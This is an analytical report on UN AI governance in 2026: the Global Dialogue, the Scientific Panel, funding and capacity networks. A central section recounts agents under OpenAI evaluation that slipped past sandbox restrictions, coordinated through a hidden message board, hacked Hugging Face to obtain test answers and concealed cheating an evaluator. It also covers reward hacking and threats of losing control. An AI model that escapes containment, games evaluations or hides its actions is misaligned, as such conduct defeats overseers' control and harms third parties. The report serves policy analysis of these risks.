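The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In 2024, South Korea hosted one of the summits on frontier AI, so Cha's colleagues may have useful experience of the safety questions that the first summary left out.

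Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors and less time to do it. Tammsaar said that he and López had worked for 248 days to prepare the Geneva meeting. The President of the General Assembly appointed the new co-chairs on 16 October 2026, 199 days before their own meeting. They have to consult governments on common understandings as well as organise the conference.

Participants at the Brookings event pointed out that governments have given the Dialogue a mandate for only one more session, while the Panel's members serve until 2029. If governments do not renew the mandate, the Panel will continue producing reports after the meetings they were meant to inform have ended.

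Speakers in Geneva had different hopes for New York. Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, wanted a flexible framework that small states could use as a template for their own laws, along with more trained regulators. Gaia Marcus, head of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted a global "floor" of minimum standards and a formal way for affected communities to influence the agenda. Finlay reported a suggestion to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes, which would take little effort and make the evidence easier for delegates to use.

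The civil society coalitions had more practical requests. They want help with visas, confirmation for people on the speakers' list, and at least two weeks' notice of panel changes. They also want the new co-chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls about halfway between the two Dialogues.

Some participants in the 8 July meeting thought that governments could agree on a few prohibitions within a year, starting with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That looks achievable, since hardly any government would want to defend such material. The same participants wanted developers to have a duty to build systems that people can control. This would address loss of control directly, but governments would have to decide what counts as control and who should test for it. Tallinn doubted that yearly meetings could keep up with such questions, because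 AI already changes every quarter and may soon change every month.

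## The September 2026 brief on losing control of AI agents

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, less than seven months after its first meeting. Its members chose the subject themselves and focused on a single event from that summer. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

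The incident filled a gap in the evidence of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In July the Panel had written that nothing guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, but its best-known examples came from laboratories. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's September brief, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions.

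The incident was also well documented. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, along with an assessment of one part of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research firms it had enlisted (Fortune, 2026). The Panel works from existing research, so it could hardly have studied an accident that a company had kept secret. One drawback of this approach is that companies that disclose their failures attract more scrutiny than companies that hide them.

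The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, so it probably rushed the text to reach them in time.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, and turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

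Between May and July 2026, agents running on these models got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The Panel says that they also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that about 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They add that OpenAI missed several chances to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and in early July the agents caused an outage in an internal system.

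### Three conditions

Bengio summarised the Panel's reasoning in the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers have long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control, he said, and this summer all three came together outside a laboratory. The incident fits them roughly like this:

- **A misaligned goal:** OpenAI wanted an honest measure of the agents' skills, but the agents went after the answers. The Panel connects such behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the reward process itself.
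- **The capability to pursue it:** The agents found and used a security flaw that nobody had known about.
- **An environment that allows it:** Some safeguards were off, staff had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and early signs led to no effective response.

These conditions make loss of control possible but not certain. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but eventually stopped them, so the incident was at most a partial and temporary loss of control. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, describes the incident more strongly, as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the AI's actions would be a serious felony if a human had committed them.

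The immediate lesson the Panel draws is that OpenAI neglected ordinary security and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. The more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. A better sandbox would address the security failures without changing what the agents were trying to achieve, and it might stop working once agents could understand and plan around it.

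One company's accident is not enough to support the graver lesson, but there is some further evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, describes a British safety evaluation in which agents running on models from both companies also took unauthorised actions online. The problem is therefore less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI. But this evidence also comes from a test, and OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That claim is plausible, but it is a company's assurance about its own products.

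The Panel says in its press release that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but also that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The members give no probability or date. They report that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think such outcomes highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This goes slightly further than the main text of the July report, which does not use the word "extinction".

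Some of the coverage was less careful. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a strong claim to rest largely on one incident. The UN News story, reprinted by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), instead describes current "firewalls" as unravelling, as if the problem were limited to one kind of security software.

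### Practices from other industries

The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and other high-risk fields manage danger, and presents these practices as options for decision-makers. It makes no recommendations, in keeping with the Panel's mandate.

One of them is incident reporting. The Panel says no single company or country sees enough AI failures to recognise every pattern. If three laboratories each notice agents leaving messages for one another, each may treat it as a curiosity, but someone with all three reports would see a trend. Governments had turned down the Advisory Body's proposal to share serious incidents at the Dialogue, and the brief gives them a reason to reconsider.

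Another is independent scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research examined one part of the incident at OpenAI's request, whereas government investigators do not need an airline's invitation to examine a plane crash. The Panel's evidence came mainly from the two companies and from investigators one of them had chosen, so the brief also lacks some independence.

The members also discuss "defence in depth", which means using several layers of safeguards in case one fails. Qinghua Lu, the Panel member who works on AI safety engineering, warned that practices borrowed from other industries may not be enough for more capable agents. She wants assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it.

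The Panel's most political suggestion is that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. At the UN, collective security usually means that states treat a threat to one of them as a threat to all. Another cross-border failure soon came to light. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as noted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

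This idea could work against the Panel's other concerns. The Security Council, the UN's main body for collective security, has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Developing countries fought for a Panel and a Dialogue in which they would have an equal voice, and many of them would lose that voice if frontier AI became mainly the Council's responsibility.

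### Did the incident pass a 2024 threshold?

In 2024 the Advisory Body named three developments that might justify a formal process towards an international AI agency: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, the deployment of untraceable systems, and signs of superintelligence.

The threshold about uncontrollable systems is the hardest to judge. One argument that the incident met it is that the agents escaped containment at a company with more money and expertise than almost any other. The Advisory Body also asked only for a "prospect", and the Panel now says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents even today.

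The counterargument is that OpenAI's failure to contain the agents does not show that agents cannot be contained. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and ignored early signs, so the accident is little evidence of what a careful developer could do. The agents also stopped when people intervened.

The incident probably met this threshold, because the Advisory Body required only a prospect, not proof that control is impossible. It is hard to see what would count as a prospect if 40 experts' doubts about existing agents do not. But a government that disagreed could cite the Panel's refusal to predict severe loss of control.

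The incident did not meet the threshold for untraceable systems, because investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, which had not deployed the research model. They may have managed this largely because OpenAI kept records and shared some of them. Tracing might be much harder if agents copied themselves to computers outside their developer's control, but the Panel does not report that these agents did so.

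Superintelligence is the weakest case. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack without instructions could count as a "sign" of it, since the Advisory Body never defined the word. But the agents fell far short of an AI more capable than any human, because they showed great skill in only one field and people were able to detect, stop and reconstruct what they had done.

The Panel could assess the evidence on each threshold, but its mandate would prevent it from telling governments to begin talks on an agency.

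### Governments and companies in the same week

Two days after the brief came out, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons. The brief can hardly have caused the meeting, since a ministerial meeting takes longer than two days to organise, but it did give the speakers new material.

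The United States did not change its position. Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was open to international oversight within the UN. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the American government as alone that week. But isolation does the United States little harm, because it has a veto and is home to many of the companies in question.

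The companies asked for more international cooperation than the American government wanted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast systems to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is a demanding standard given OpenAI's own tests that summer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what frontier models can do.

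Both men's proposals overlap with the practices in the brief, but that is weak evidence that the brief influenced them. In August, before the brief existed, OpenAI had published plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central incident response team.

Bengio also spoke to the Council and went well beyond the brief. In the text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe before anyone trains or deploys it. He called the dangers "real and imminent", although the Panel had declined to estimate their timing. A rule prevents the Panel from recommending anything, but Bengio, its best-known member, was entitled to do so as an individual. However, news reports introduced him as the Panel's co-chair,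 and many listeners must have found it hard to tell his opinions from its findings.

Governments had other concerns about AI besides loss of control. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The UN said equitable access was a major theme, alongside control and accountability. Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as three existential threats.

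### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the most detailed criticism of the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the Panel chose this case, and why it treated the breach as a problem of agents instead of a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives a system a fixed goal, blocks the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. Dignum had also criticised the July report.

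They also object to the Panel's language. The members write that agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group, and compare some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, and reveals no intentions. The Panel does say that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". But that disclaimer does not justify a word like "willingly", which the members could have left out.

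The language could matter in court. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions risk building the company's defence for it.

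Misalignment and misconduct are compatible explanations. In response to the claim that the AI only did what OpenAI told it to do, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that misalignment was always expected to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips, with terrible results for the person who gave it. A company that knows its training can produce this kind of behaviour, and turns off safeguards anyway, is more to blame than one that could not have known.

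Tucker and colleagues make a better argument about remedies when they say that liability for corporate misconduct is sufficient reason to act, without appeal to a disputed risk of catastrophe. That seems right for this incident. The Panel discusses civil liability but stresses how hard it is to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm. This last difficulty is the main reason liability cannot be enough on its own. A company can pay for a breached database, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or killed the victims. To decide what reasonable care means, a court will also need the sort of technical evidence the Panel collected.

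Their complaint is mainly about accountability. Someone who puts development first could also object that the Panel used its first brief on a frontier risk when many governments had asked for help with capacity. But one brief is weak evidence of a pattern, and half the headline findings in July were about development. The subject also bears on human rights. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), published in October by Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, treats human control of agents as a human rights issue.

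The Panel could answer critics of its priorities most simply by publishing a second brief, on the AI divide or on children. It does not seem to have done so by early December 2026.

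## What had been delivered by the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Advisory Body had recommended in 2024, were working. The UN had also launched a network for AI training and computing, but it had barely started work. The Global Fund for AI was still a proposal.

| No. | Recommendation of 2024 | Closest counterpart in December 2026 | Money and staff | Stage |
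|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International scientific panel | The Panel | Unpaid members, UN staff, donations from three governments and a private fund | Working |
| 2 | Policy dialogue | The Dialogue | Existing UN resources, with staff from four UN bodies | Working, with one more session planned |
| 3 | AI standards exchange | AI Standards Exchange Database | Three standards organisations | Partly working |
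| 4 | Capacity development network | Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building | Members' own resources | Launched in July 2026 |
| 5 | Global fund for AI | A proposal for $3 billion | No known pledges | Not begun |
| 6 | Global AI data framework | UN working group on data governance | Staff from the UN's trade and development agency | Under discussion |
| 7 | AI office | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Part of the UN Secretariat | Working, with a wider remit |

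The Panel is the furthest along. On 22 November it released another thematic brief, on capacity-building, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. Its members emphasise that it is valuable for countries to test AI systems in their own languages, which can show where the systems fall short or are unsafe. The brief partly addresses the criticism that the Panel was putting frontier risk first. Tanner and colleagues list three more planned subjects: the environment, child safety, and how well existing rules work.

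The standards exchange and the data framework have only partial counterparts. In July 2025 the ITU and two other standards organisations, ISO and IEC, launched a database of AI standards. This covers only the easy part of the proposal, as the Advisory Body also wanted shared definitions and a search for gaps. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data. The group covers all kinds of data, including the data used to train AI.

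The envoy's office that had housed the Advisory Body's secretariat became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025. It now does much of what the Advisory Body's members wanted from an AI office, including coordinating the Panel's secretariat, but it also covers other digital policy.

The three recommendations that mainly serve development (the network, the fund and the data framework) have made the least progress, even though governments ranked capacity-building first in the Dialogue's consultations. This is probably because computing power for dozens of countries costs much more than a panel of unpaid experts or a two-day meeting.

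### The Global Fund for AI

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options rather than creating a fund. Guterres set out these options in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

He sorted countries into five tiers. Most tier 0 countries have no national AI strategy, few specialists, and unreliable electricity and internet connections. Tier 1 countries have some computing equipment in a university or ministry and a few trial projects in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build leading models. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

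The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Guterres argues for grants because private investors earn too little in these countries to invest there on their own. Once a country has basic skills and equipment, development banks and later private investors become more interested, so the fund could close after reaching its goals.

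These are modest sums for each country. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year. With that, a government could train officials and rent computing power, but not build anything close to a frontier model.

Most of the money would come from governments and philanthropists. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate.

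He cited as a precedent the airline ticket charge that helps to fund Unitaid, a global health organisation. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. The example is less encouraging than he implied, because the charge took almost two decades to raise less than he wants for AI, and passengers had to pay it, whereas technology companies could decline to contribute.

Other options in the United Nations report include bonds backed by donors' future payments, which have worked for vaccines, and cancelling a country's debt if it spends the money on AI instead. Guterres also wanted the fund to publish its contributions and decisions, and to pay out some grants only when countries reach agreed targets. The South Centre asked in Geneva for financing and measurable progress, and this plan proposes both.

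An African summit announced a $60 billion AI fund in early 2025, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment. In response to the objection that the world already has enough AI funds, Guterres said that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. But he conceded that a growing number of funds could compete with one another and duplicate work.

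Soon after the report, Guterres said he would "soon begin consultations" on setting up the fund. In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, he chose $3 billion as the target, the top of his earlier range. On 6 July, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations. On 23 November, the UN's news service still described the fund as his proposal, and no donor seems to have announced a pledge or a payment by then.

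The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, the progress tracker's page for this part of the Compact, marks the financing milestone "Completed". That is accurate because the milestone was to submit a report, but a reader could easily conclude that the money had been found, when no country is known to have received any.

The fund's $3 billion target is small compared with what the AI industry earns and spends. Guterres said that it is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, and that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025.

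These comparisons show that the fund is affordable, but they don't give anyone a reason to pay for it. A government that gives $100 million to a hospital programme can point to the patients it helped. The benefits of helping a country reach "tier 1" are harder to see. Technology companies have a clearer reason to contribute, since a country with trained officials and reliable computing is a better customer. That motive might bring in money, but it would also strengthen the concern that the fund could make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies.

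### A network with few results so far

The capacity network launched on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue, at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. Governments nominate its members, which are mainly universities, research centres and civil society organisations. The members are supposed to share expertise, computing power, datasets, models and training materials.

The network spans 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). The Center, at Fudan University in Shanghai, is a founding member. Institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam signed the cooperation framework at the launch, as did the African Union. The signatories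 include several countries that would use the help and some that could provide it, but not the United States, which has most of the computing power.

Several members say they played a large part in creating the network. The Fudan centre writes that it led the core preparatory work and developed the network with partners from Senegal, India and elsewhere. The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces it to cooperation between Kenya, a Saudi government agency and a research centre in Riyadh. Both accounts could be partly true, and the competing claims suggest that governments see some prestige in helping poorer countries with AI.

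Evidence that the network itself has provided anything is harder to find. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Fudan centre had trained officials and researchers from the global South in AI ethics, security and international cooperation over the previous year. That training came before the network's launch, so it shows only what one member can offer.

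The German member, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), trains local experts to assess how AI affects the common good. But HIIG (2026) described the network as in an "early, constitutive phase", with members still setting up its structures and procedures. In July the founders were still planning an interim secretariat.

Mehdi Snene, a senior official in the UN's digital office, seems aware of the danger that nothing more will follow. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), he said the network must produce measurable projects and not exist "merely for the sake of networking". He also wanted it to match available resources with real needs, which would be useful even without a large fund. If a university in one country has spare computing time and a health ministry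 in another has data it cannot process, they mostly need someone to introduce them and arrange access.

After five months, it is too early to call the network a failure. A fair test by mid-2027 would be how much computing time it has provided to members that lacked it, and how many people it has trained who would not otherwise have had a place.

### Effects on governments and companies

A citation is weak evidence of influence. People who draft laws often cite a respected body to support a decision they had already made, and lawyers cite almost anything that helps their client. Stronger evidence would be a change that came after the UN's work, resembles it more than it resembles other sources, and probably would not have happened without it.

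By this standard, the clearest effects are small. More than 20 governments nominated centres for the capacity network because Guterres invited them to, and without that invitation they would have had no network to join. Germany's foreign ministry, for example, chose HIIG.

The Dialogue's contribution to children's rights is less clear. Governments and UN agencies used the Dialogue to launch the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, which 5Rights presents as a result of its own campaign. The G7 had also called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier, so many of these governments were probably ready to act on the subject anyway.

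In June 2026 Guterres also asked major AI companies to disclose their systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. In July he said that "a few companies", which he did not name, had taken first steps. Some large technology companies had already published emissions figures and set clean energy targets, so only a new disclosure, such as water use for each data centre, would show that his request had an effect.

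His AI Child Safety Pledge says companies should prove that any system children can reach is safe before deployment, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in distress to a real person. Any company could adopt these three rules immediately, and outsiders could check at least the last one quite easily.

Some AI policies that look like effects of the UN reports came before them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. This access resembles the independent scrutiny that the Panel later discussed, but the order came four weeks before the Panel's first report. The European Union's AI Act also became law before the Advisory Body finished its final report.

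In 2026 the EU, by contrast, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although it had strongly supported the Panel.

The Panel may have had more influence on how experts describe the problem. Participants at the Brookings event in July thought that different international forums were converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. This is plausible, but the two reports share a chair and have similar findings, so it is almost impossible to tell how much each contributed.

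### Agreements made outside the UN

In the autumn of 2026, several governments made agreements on AI, and the UN had little to do with the most important ones. A publication from the Center on International Cooperation describes three levels of activity around the General Assembly in September: groups of like-minded countries, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own new processes. It suggests that these efforts might eventually come together at the UN.

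Before the US–China deal, the Advisory Body and the Panel had both discussed sharing information about incidents. But a simpler explanation for the deal than UN influence is that two rivals with powerful AI systems both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. They also dealt with each other directly. Kuo's *Will China Fill the UN Leadership Gap?* discusses reports that President Xi would skip the Assembly before meeting Trump in Washington.

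The White House also reached its own accord with AI companies that autumn. The UN probably had little influence on it. On 22 September Trump told the Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Guterres argued that this sort of approach would not be enough. A week before the speech, he said that voluntary, isolated and unverifiable pauses "will not address the problem", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He has a point about verification, since a company that slows down without being able to check its competitors may fall behind. But an imperfect agreement between the two leading AI powers could reduce risk sooner than a better one among 193 states.

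The UN had a much larger role in the Special Summit on AI Safety, which it hosted with Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, Guterres asked governments to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He had already called for work on it in September, so the summit was mainly a second attempt to win support for the framework.

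The framework would also include more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would restore part of what governments removed from the Dialogue's mandate in 2025. So far it is only a request, and governments would have to agree to start talks.

The summit combined safety with development more closely than most earlier meetings. Participants supported an international effort to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global South, but none of this provided chips or money by itself.

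Some ideas at the summit came from outside the UN. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a call by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. In this case the UN seems to have spread an existing idea to more countries, which is useful.

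Two leaders suggested ways to influence companies without a treaty. President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted it to be "a condition of the sale" that buyers could switch off an AI model in an emergency.

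Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large AI company could ignore its conditions with little consequence, but would find it much harder to ignore the same conditions from 50 countries. The UN would be fairly well suited to drafting such terms, because governments could use them in contracts without waiting for the United States to agree.

Countries without leading AI companies do not all want the same thing. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing the development of frontier AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A risk framework would probably need to include access to technology to win Pakistan's support.

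### Less money and a new Secretary-General

Member states owed the UN $1.6 billion in annual dues at the end of 2025, which Guterres called unacceptable, as Kuo notes. The Assembly also approved a smaller regular budget for 2026. Governments told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so when those resources shrink, AI staff must compete for funding with the rest of the UN's staff.

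The shortage's exact effect on the two bodies is hard to measure because donors and several UN agencies share the costs, but it probably makes donors more important and so exposes the Panel to more doubts about their influence. The shortage also makes it harder for the UN to ask the same governments for another $3 billion.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have only about four months before the second Dialogue and will also inherit the 2027 review of the Compact.

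The Panel and the Dialogue's second session are fairly safe, because the Assembly created them and the new Secretary-General cannot simply drop them. The fund, the child safety pledge, the environmental initiative and the risk framework depend much more on Guterres personally. A successor who wanted to repair relations with Washington might let some of them lapse. But a new Secretary-General may find it easier to approach donors who have heard the same appeal from Guterres for more than a year.

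### Too young to judge, or too weak by design?

The case for patience is strongest for the Panel, which first met only nine months ago. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a rough guide to how quickly a scientific body can affect governments. Two UN agencies set it up in 1988, and it published its first report in August 1990. That December the General Assembly began negotiations on a climate treaty, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992.

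On the climate schedule, counting from the AI Panel's first report in July 2026, the Assembly would have opened treaty talks in November 2026 and governments would adopt a treaty in about April 2028. Guterres made his call from Bridgetown that November, but he was about to leave office, and the Assembly had not opened talks. The AI process is slightly behind the climate one, though not by enough to prove much. The AI Panel also wrote its first report in about six weeks, so its 2027 report may be a fairer starting point for the comparison.

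The comparison is less comforting in other ways. Diplomats in climate talks start from findings that their own officials have approved, but officials will not approve the AI Panel's findings. The United States also joined the 1992 climate treaty, whereas in 2026 it voted against appointing the AI Panel's members.

Even the climate panel's early success had limited results. The 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Rich countries accepted binding limits in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. If AI followed that timetable, the first binding limits would come in 2033. That might be acceptable for the slower parts of the development agenda, but far too late for a technology that changes from one quarter to the next.

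The opposing argument is that time alone will not fix the problem. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN cannot enforce what participants agree on. Governments have also restricted what both bodies may do, and all the money for capacity-building is voluntary.

Governments wrote these restrictions and can change them. The climate panel also had no power to regulate, yet governments negotiated a treaty after its first report. The larger obstacle is that the government of the country with the most AI computing power does not want global rules, and a stronger mandate for the Panel would not change that.

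The proposal's newness is a poor excuse for the delay in starting the fund. The Advisory Body recommended the fund more than two years ago, and Guterres published a detailed plan 17 months ago. It needs only a few donors willing to start with less than $3 billion, and does not depend on new science, a treaty or American consent.

Other useful steps would cost even less. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue give regulators practical tools, such as standards for buying AI systems, rules for disclosing information about models, and methods for reporting incidents. A small country could put these into its own contracts and regulations straight away and find out whether they work without waiting for a global agreement.
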